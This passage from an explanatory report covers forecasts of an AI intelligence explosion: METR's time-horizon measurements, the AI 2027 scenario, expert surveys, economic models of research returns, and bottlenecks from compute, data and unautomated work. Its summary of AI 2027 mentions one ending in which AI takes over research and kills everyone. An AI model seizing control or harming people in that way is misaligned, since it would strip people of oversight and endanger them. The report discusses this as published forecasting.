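Reinforcement learning moved forecasts for two reasons. It gave developers another way to improve models with more compute, after ever larger pretraining runs had delivered less than they hoped. It also worked best on mathematics and code, and coding is the skill AI companies most need for their own research.

But this kind of training needs a reliable checker. A program can test in seconds whether an answer is 42, but not whether a research direction is worth two years of work. DeepSeek reported no huge improvement over its earlier model in software engineering. How far skill learned on checkable problems carries over to the rest of research became and remains one of the main disagreements between people who expect an explosion soon and people who don't.

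### METR's time horizon

By early 2025, models were mastering individual tests so quickly that a high score revealed little about the distance left to go. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, wanted a scale on which GPT-2 and the latest model could both have a place. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using human time. They worked as follows:

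1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. A longer one, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, took eight hours.
2. They had skilled professionals do the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The attempts came to 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.
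3. They had each model attempt each task about eight times and scored the results automatically.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length.
5. They found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve is

p = σ((log h − log t) · β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%, so a task exactly as long as the horizon gets a 50% chance. Suppose that a model has a horizon of one hour and succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks. The curve then gives it a 20% chance on a task of five hours.

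The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. If that pace continued, then sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031 models would reach tasks that take a person a month of working time.

The growth in models' horizons gave forecasters a way to get from measured progress to a date, which they had lacked in the 2010s. Even large measurement errors change the date surprisingly little. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the models would need a little over three extra doublings, which would take about two years. Someone who rejects the forecast has to argue that the growth will slow or that the tasks are the wrong kind.

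A two-hour horizon on the chart refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. It does not mean that the model can do half of everything an office worker does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people it timed were new to each project, like a freelancer on the first day. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

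Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar. He is right that nobody would employ a programmer who failed half the time. But although the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, it had doubled at almost the same rate, so it trailed by only about sixteen months. Many jobs need 99% reliability, and nobody had good measurements at that level.

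In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin made the more serious complaint that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, mistakes are penalized in few of them, and none involves working with other people. Kwa and colleagues had rated their longer tasks for this kind of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones but were improving on them about as fast as on the cleaner ones. This partly answers the complaint, although even METR's messiest tasks were tidier than most jobs.

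### Faster doubling, and too few long tasks

In January 2026 METR published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double.

| Period | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The horizon grows about 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, compared with about 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days. If it kept doubling every 89 days, models would be able to complete month-long tasks years earlier than Kwa and colleagues had projected.

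There are reasons to doubt that the apparent acceleration since 2023 would continue. Part of it came from the choice of tasks, because the revised set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. Another part may have been a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. Companies at first used little compute for it and could increase the amount quickly, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of their spending.

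The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length. For models, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in 2024, which probably explains some of the fast progress in those two years.

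By 2026 METR was also running out of hard tasks for its test. It measures the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the longest. METR put the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With so few failures, small choices in the analysis also began to affect the estimates. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

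Longer tasks take a lot of work to make, because someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one to find out how long it takes. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design a new test for AI models, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

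### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how an intelligence explosion might happen. A fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. Later that year its AI systems take over the research, and by the end of the year they are superintelligent. In one ending the company slows down and people keep control, and in the other the AI kills everyone by mid-2030.

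The story was based on two calculations of when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering problems, then added time for each gap between those problems and real work. Their median dates were 2027 and 2028.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that four times out of five things would go more slowly, though many readers took the title for a firm prediction. He and others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The single most likely year was roughly 2027, and the most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

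Kokotajlo came to expect AGI soon long before Lifland did. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates below, by which each man thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving.

| When he said it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
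| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2022 Lifland moved his forecast to an earlier date because models had done much better on mathematics and general-knowledge tests than he had predicted. He thought GPT-4 had probably contributed to his next revision. He had earlier discounted short timelines because he thought people who chose to work on AI safety were likely to believe in them anyway.

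### The doubts of 2025

Most AI researchers did not expect anything like *AI 2027*. In March 2025 the AAAI, whose fellows Etzioni had polled nine years before, published a report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, of whom about two-thirds were academics and a fifth worked for companies. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses the report identified, including poor long-term planning, no ability to keep learning after training, and gaps in causal reasoning.

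The question behind the 76% figure asked whether scaling would be enough and gave no date, though people often quote the figure as a forecast that AGI is far away. A respondent could believe that AGI needs one more important idea and also expect someone to have it next year. For an intelligence explosion, it matters whether present methods can produce systems that do AI research well without being AGI. Such systems might find whatever is missing, unless doing research requires the missing abilities. Planning a long project and learning from its results certainly sound like things a researcher needs.

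In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, published the first results from a standing panel of several hundred experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

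Each expert had predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened, not how likely that scenario was. An expert who was certain of moderate progress might still guess that 23% of colleagues would call it rapid. The discussion of *Introducing LEAP* shows that the institute corrected its wording after a reader objected. The answers suggest that the experts took rapid progress seriously but expected most of their colleagues to conclude that it had not happened.

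By then Kokotajlo and Lifland were pushing back their own forecasts. Kokotajlo said in November that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland had pushed his dates back in July, after correcting their model and after a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and he did so again when the group built a new model. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, instead of 2027, and gave 2034 as their new date for superintelligence.

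Kokotajlo and Lifland had become more cautious, but by less than the reports suggested. The reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's result using Lifland's median assumptions, and several presented that result as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had actually moved two to three years later since April 2025, and Lifland's three to four years later. By November 2026, the group was again forecasting fully automated AI research in 2027.

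## The feedback loop written as an equation

Automated AI research would cause an intelligence explosion only if the gains do not shrink too fast from one generation to the next, which is the premise missing from Good's argument. Economists now express this premise using a number, r, which they estimate from the history of research. If r is above 1, progress speeds itself up. Most estimates for AI are somewhat above 1, but the data are so poor that the true value could easily be below 1.

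### From effort and difficulty to data

When Yudkowsky named the missing quantity in 2013, he wanted each side to write its assumed returns as a curve, so that people could use history to rule some out. The most pessimistic curve was a logarithm, as in many search problems, where each equal gain in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. If the factor is ten, a million units of thinking yield 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 6 in thinking raises the total to only 6.000003. Yudkowsky also pointed out that human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This counts against the logarithm, at least for brains, but gives no figure for AI research.

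In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom expressed the rate at which intelligence rises as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Once AI supplies most of the effort, every improvement adds to optimization power, so progress accelerates unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast. But nobody had units for either quantity, and it wasn't clear whether difficulty rises or falls. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that costs fall as an industry produces more, which looks like falling difficulty, though part of the fall comes from advances made outside the industry.

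Growth economists had been measuring something similar for years. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues published a study of research effort and results in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Keeping progress at the same rate took substantially more research effort over time, because people had already made the easier discoveries.

Whether this rules out an intelligence explosion depends on how much more effort each advance requires. In the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman gives the example of computer chips, where the labour needed grew 18-fold while computing performance grew about a million-fold. Labour therefore doubled a little over 4 times while performance doubled about 20 times, which is nearly five doublings of performance for each doubling of labour. If the computers had been doing the research,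 every advance would have supplied far more labour than the next one needed.

They weren't, so no explosion followed. The chip figure is also too generous here, because Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes both equipment and people. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the same approach to AI software.

### What the equation contains

Chan and colleagues use a simple version of this model, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Jones:

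dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Software quality. If A measures efficiency, doubling it means getting the same result from half the compute |
| t | Time, so dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising |
| E | Effective research labour, human or AI |
| λ (lambda) | How much extra labour helps. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work |
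| β (beta) | How quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves |

The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

This is Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty. If a company has a fixed number of human researchers, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. To keep growth steady, the company has to keep hiring.

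Full automation changes this because the researchers are now software too. If a model becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives

growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β).

The growth rate now depends only on A. It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Economists define r as λ/β, so growth accelerates when r exceeds 1. r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, each round of research makes a bigger next round possible. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate.

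On the day automation is complete, E is the number estimated earlier, between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers at a single company. Chan and colleagues expect efficiency gains at today's pace to multiply this workforce by another hundred within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. The time is uncertain because the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Much of the fall comes from better software, but some comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't add researchers if the stock of chips is fixed.

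### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone reduce the compute needed for training.

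For contrast, suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last. The table gives both cases in months.

| Doubling | Length if r = 1.39 | Total time | Length if r = 0.8 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 6th | 1.1 | 15.1 | 9.0 | 39 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17 | 13.6 | 75 |

In the first case, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by the end progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. An advance that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. In the second case, nine doublings take more than six years, and by the end progress is less than a third as fast as at the start.

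The first case has an odd consequence. The doublings get shorter by a fixed proportion, so their lengths add up to a finite total even if there are infinitely many of them:

4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months.

The infinitely many doublings after the ninth would all have to fit into about seven weeks, so software quality would become infinite before the twentieth month. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and this model has one whenever r stays above 1.

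Nobody working on these models seems to expect that. The infinity comes from assuming that the same equation holds however large A and E become. Eventually r must fall below 1, because computers and algorithms have physical limits. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can work at once, so infinite labour would give infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates of λ and β are used in this example, find that absurd. Experiments take time to run, and some discoveries have to come after others. Economists have tested the model mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than a doubling every fortnight.

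The earlier part of the calculation can still be useful despite the singularity. Exponential growth, for example, describes bacteria in a fresh dish well, although it gives absurd results if continued for long enough. But nobody knows where the equation stops working. If it fails after 500-fold progress, the tenfold acceleration happens roughly as calculated, but if it fails after fourfold progress, almost none of that acceleration happens.

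The value of r also leaves out the initial jump in the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues start from today's doubling time, which assumes that replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers has no immediate effect. If automation instead increased effective labour tenfold overnight, with r at 0.8, the figures from the second case in the table imply that the pace would jump about sixfold and then gradually fall. It would return to today's rate in a little over two years, after about five years' worth of software progress. An r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration, but automation could still cause a large one-off burst.

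### Estimates of r and their biases

If software has improved at a steady pace, we can estimate r from two growth rates. The ratio E^λ / A^β is then constant, so its numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which means r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. If research effort doubled twice while software quality doubled three times, r would be 1.5.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI. They took the rate of software progress from earlier studies and used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, though Chan and colleagues describe this proxy as a count of authors. The central estimate was 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning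 ran from 0.38 to 2.71. All three central estimates were between about 1.2 and 1.9, but only the interval for language models was entirely above 1.

They also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute since the release of ChatGPT. Software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, spending on compute 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of the effort, r is about 0.96. Switching between two reasonable measures of effort therefore moves the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

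The growth of compute probably makes the historical estimates too high. Researchers had far more hardware every year, and some of their discoveries work well only on large systems. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small gains with little. Davidson suggests researchers may have been picking the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so there would be no new scale to explore.

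This bias could be enormous. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an experiment in which researchers retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations. The innovations they examined had made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. This is a good reason to distrust an r calculated from years of rapid hardware growth. Progress could still continue on a fixed stock of chips, since the existing stock is already huge and people may not have exhausted what works at that scale.

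Counting papers or authors could push the estimate of r either way. Language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, yet a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. Including all of computer vision would add many people whose work had nothing to do with language models. The error matters when the omitted fields grew at a different rate from the ones counted. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so adding it to the OpenAI figures would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

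Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining and ignore later improvements, such as reinforcement learning and better tools for the model. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although one brilliant researcher may find things that no number of mediocre ones would.

The 17-month example uses a λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. They hoped that the ratio λ/β would be reliable even if the separate values weren't. A reliable ratio would be enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. Halving both λ and β leaves their ratio, r, at 1.39 but lengthens the time to a tenfold acceleration from 17 months to about 32.

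None of this justifies much confidence about whether the true value is above or below 1. The estimates also leave out any shortage of compute for experiments, and Ho and Whitfill reckon that accounting for one could bring all of them below 1. They concluded that more statistical analysis of old data would add little, and proposed experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

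### Cheaper researchers or better ones

The step from better software to more researchers, E = kA, is exact if "better" means cheaper to run, but much more doubtful if it means more capable. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli similarly objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

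Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore splits A into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. A software-driven explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in research, and research needs all of them in fixed proportions. However cheap the AI becomes, people still have to do the remaining tenth, so research can go at most ten times as fast as it would with people alone. Now suppose AI learns to do more of the tasks but gets no cheaper to run. The company has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work. The number of automated researchers doesn't grow, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

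Each condition has its own version of r:

- Efficiency: r_E = λη / β
- Capability: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of human-only tasks falls by μ%. The symbol σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another, with 0 meaning not at all. An explosion requires both r_E and r_C to exceed 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divided the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year, in logarithmic units) by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies (0.86) and got 1.07. Capability was harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. He used METR's time horizon instead, and assumed that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimated from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing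 the horizon growth that came from more compute, he got 3.45.

He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs:

| | Baseline | Range covering 95% of runs | Runs above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (r_E) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability (r_C) | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The comparison between the two conditions is more useful. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

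That growth rate is also the one his sources disagree on most. Prices of openly available models suggest 1.17 a year, while the experiment with older designs suggests 0.09 once scale-dependent gains are removed. With the lower figure, r_E would be about 0.1 and there would be no explosion, however quickly AI learned new tasks.

The capability figure is less certain than its size suggests. Tadepalli's estimate of how research work is spread over long tasks depends on only 15 METR tasks of more than four hours. The longest is no more than 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. His model also never reaches full automation, and it treats superhuman judgement about what to research only as a gain in efficiency. If AI systems became much better than people at choosing experiments, progress could be faster than he calculates.

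### The time between generations

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in software immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and shows that it decides whether a singularity is possible. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 in both cases.)

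Suppose every generation takes three months. The first doubles software quality, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. After a year quality has risen by a factor of about a thousand, and after two years by a factor of about 69 billion. This is far faster than exponential growth, but quality never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date and each multiplies quality by a finite amount.

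For growth to reach infinity in a finite time, the generations have to get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs doing research took two years to double the speed of computers, they would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings.

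Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, which he calls the Zeno condition after the ancient paradoxes about infinitely many steps. The improvements must also add up to more than any finite limit. This second condition is easy to meet, since adding the same small amount each generation is enough if the generations shorten quickly. But if generation times can't fall below some minimum, there is no singularity, however fast the gains grow.

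A minimum time for the loop seems almost certain. Ord gives examples of loops that take decades (inventing a new way to print chips), months (improving pretraining) and seconds (rewriting the instructions and tools around a model). The shortest loops change only a small part of the system and would soon run out of improvements. In the 17-month example, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months, which is less time than some companies need to finish a training run. This is still possible, since a single run could bring several doublings at once, but the smooth curve soon stops matching the way people build models.

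Ord thinks it more plausible that progress would start at the speed of human research and accelerate as AI shortens each generation. Once the generations can't get much shorter, growth would settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, then level off as software approaches some limit. An equation with a singularity might describe the period of acceleration quite well.

During that period, it would be hard to tell what was coming next. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and growth kept rising in this way, it would never reach a singularity, though many people would conclude that it was heading for one. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the process, so an r measured over a year or two is only limited evidence. Ord suggests that the leading companies should have to report their generation times, especially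 for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite without a remarkable change in intelligence, because an infinite horizon would mean only that a system never fails at the kind of tasks METR uses. The system might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

Even without a singularity, steady progress could be fast enough to cause concern. If automation made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, AI would still advance as much each year as it would in a decade of research at the human pace.

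## What could stop or slow the feedback loop

Even if r is above 1, a company with millions of automated researchers could run short of chips for experiments and data for training. Training runs also take time, and people may still have to do part of the work. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could overcome all of these limits, but they call the evidence mixed and partly indirect.

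### Compute for experiments

If a thousand times as many researchers share a fixed stock of chips, each gets a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. They might still do well by planning experiments more carefully, testing ideas on small models and dropping weak ideas early. Or most of them might be left waiting for chips.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is 2, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use four times as much compute per researcher as before. If it is 0.5, the company will use only about 1.4 times as much. If it is 0, the ratio won't change, just as a taxi firm needs one driver per cab whatever drivers cost.

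The table shows how total research effort changes when a company adds researchers but no compute. It assumes the two inputs are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the effort | 250,000 times | None |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | None |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 14 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
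| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Below 1 there is always a ceiling, but it can be high enough to allow a large burst of progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations of headcounts, pay and chip rental costs, each for one company in one year. When they treated compute itself as the input, the estimate was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily replace compute. It fell to −0.10 when they instead used the number of experiments near the size of the company's training runs. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

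The same history can support opposite answers, as a hypothetical company illustrates. Over several years, its staff grows 26-fold, while its research compute and training runs both grow 10,000-fold. Compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay.

- **Counting compute:** compute per researcher has risen about 380-fold after a tenfold fall in its relative price. The elasticity is log 380 / log 10, or 2.58. The company seems to have switched readily from people to compute.
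- **Counting large experiments:** each experiment now takes 10,000 times as much compute, so it costs 1,000 times as much relative to pay. Yet experiments per researcher have fallen only 26-fold. The elasticity is log 26 / log 1,000, or 0.47. The company seems to have kept paying for experiments because people could not replace them.

The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu see a statistical reason to think they do. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if compute alone were the right measure.

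But their data on experiments are very weak. They took one press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which about 90% of its research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no good evidence that it did.

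The condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. When that share is half and r is 1.39, the product is only about 0.7. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. A fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough to cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

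More efficient algorithms would not remove this bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would help. If a model a thousandth of the size could answer the same question, researchers could run a thousand times as many experiments. A single improvement of this kind would only raise the limit on progress, so researchers would have to keep finding new ones, but millions of AI researchers could work on that.

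OpenAI used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss accurately, which is encouraging, but it had already chosen the design. It's harder to tell from a small model whether a new design will work at a large scale, especially since some of the most valuable past innovations barely help small models.

### Data and slow feedback

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are. Where a computer can check the answers, reinforcement learning avoids both problems because the model learns from its own attempts.

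This makes the speed of checking very important. If a test of a program takes one minute, a single computer can run about 10,000 in a week. An experiment on living cells may take two weeks, and more chips won't make the cells grow faster. Much of AI research is closer to testing a program. An AI system can change some code, time it and immediately see whether it runs faster. But finding out whether a new network design is better may take a long training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up the search for new designs less than work such as making models cheaper to run.

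They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. As Chalmers had argued, the feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could continue even if progress in biology or management stayed slow. A shortage of data outside computing might not stop an explosion, but it could greatly limit what the explosion achieved.

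Even an AI system that was good only at research on algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could spread AI's gains to subjects where data are scarce.

Data could also hold back the narrow loop. Beren Millidge, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of it came from better filtering of internet text, which looks like a one-off gain. Some came from better material for the later stages of training, including the environments in which models practise, and AI systems could help make more such material.

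### Work that AI cannot do

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that AI can do everything except five days of choosing directions and judging results. If AI does its part 100 times as fast as people, the project takes just under six days, a 17-fold speedup. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, the speedup is still slightly less than 20-fold. Even infinitely fast AI could not do better than 20-fold, because the five days of human work remain. The formula is

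speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

where h is the share of the work that people still do and s is how many times faster AI does the rest.

Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the 100-day project, making AI ten times faster at the work it already does would barely help. Teaching it to do half of the remaining human work would raise the maximum speedup from 20-fold to 40-fold.

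The ceiling can therefore rise during the research. If the human share of the work halved every six months, the maximum speedup would rise from 20-fold to 320-fold in two years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their model, progress in one area of research helps others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

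This is a good answer to the claim that one unautomated step must always stop an explosion. It doesn't show that a software-driven explosion would happen, because the model also includes hardware and the wider economy. It also doesn't show that automation will be fast enough. Chan and colleagues say nobody has data on which research tasks will remain difficult to automate, or how much those tasks would hold up the rest.

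Uneven automation could also produce a short spurt that looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45%, and cutting it to a thousandth reduces the total by just under 50%. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become only twice as efficient.

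Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) to an apple-picking robot that is cheap to run but can reach only the low branches. The robot may pick as many apples as a person, but once it has cleared the low branches, running it again achieves little. *Does AI speed up research?* gives the model's estimate that in March 2026 agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human labour, but that running an agent twice did not double this gain.

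The apple-picking argument is a reason not to multiply an agent's first success by the number of copies a company can run. It is weaker evidence about later models, which might solve harder problems. The most important question is how quickly AI learns the parts of research it can't yet do, and neither this argument nor the formula for unautomated work answers it.

### Training runs and limits to parallel research

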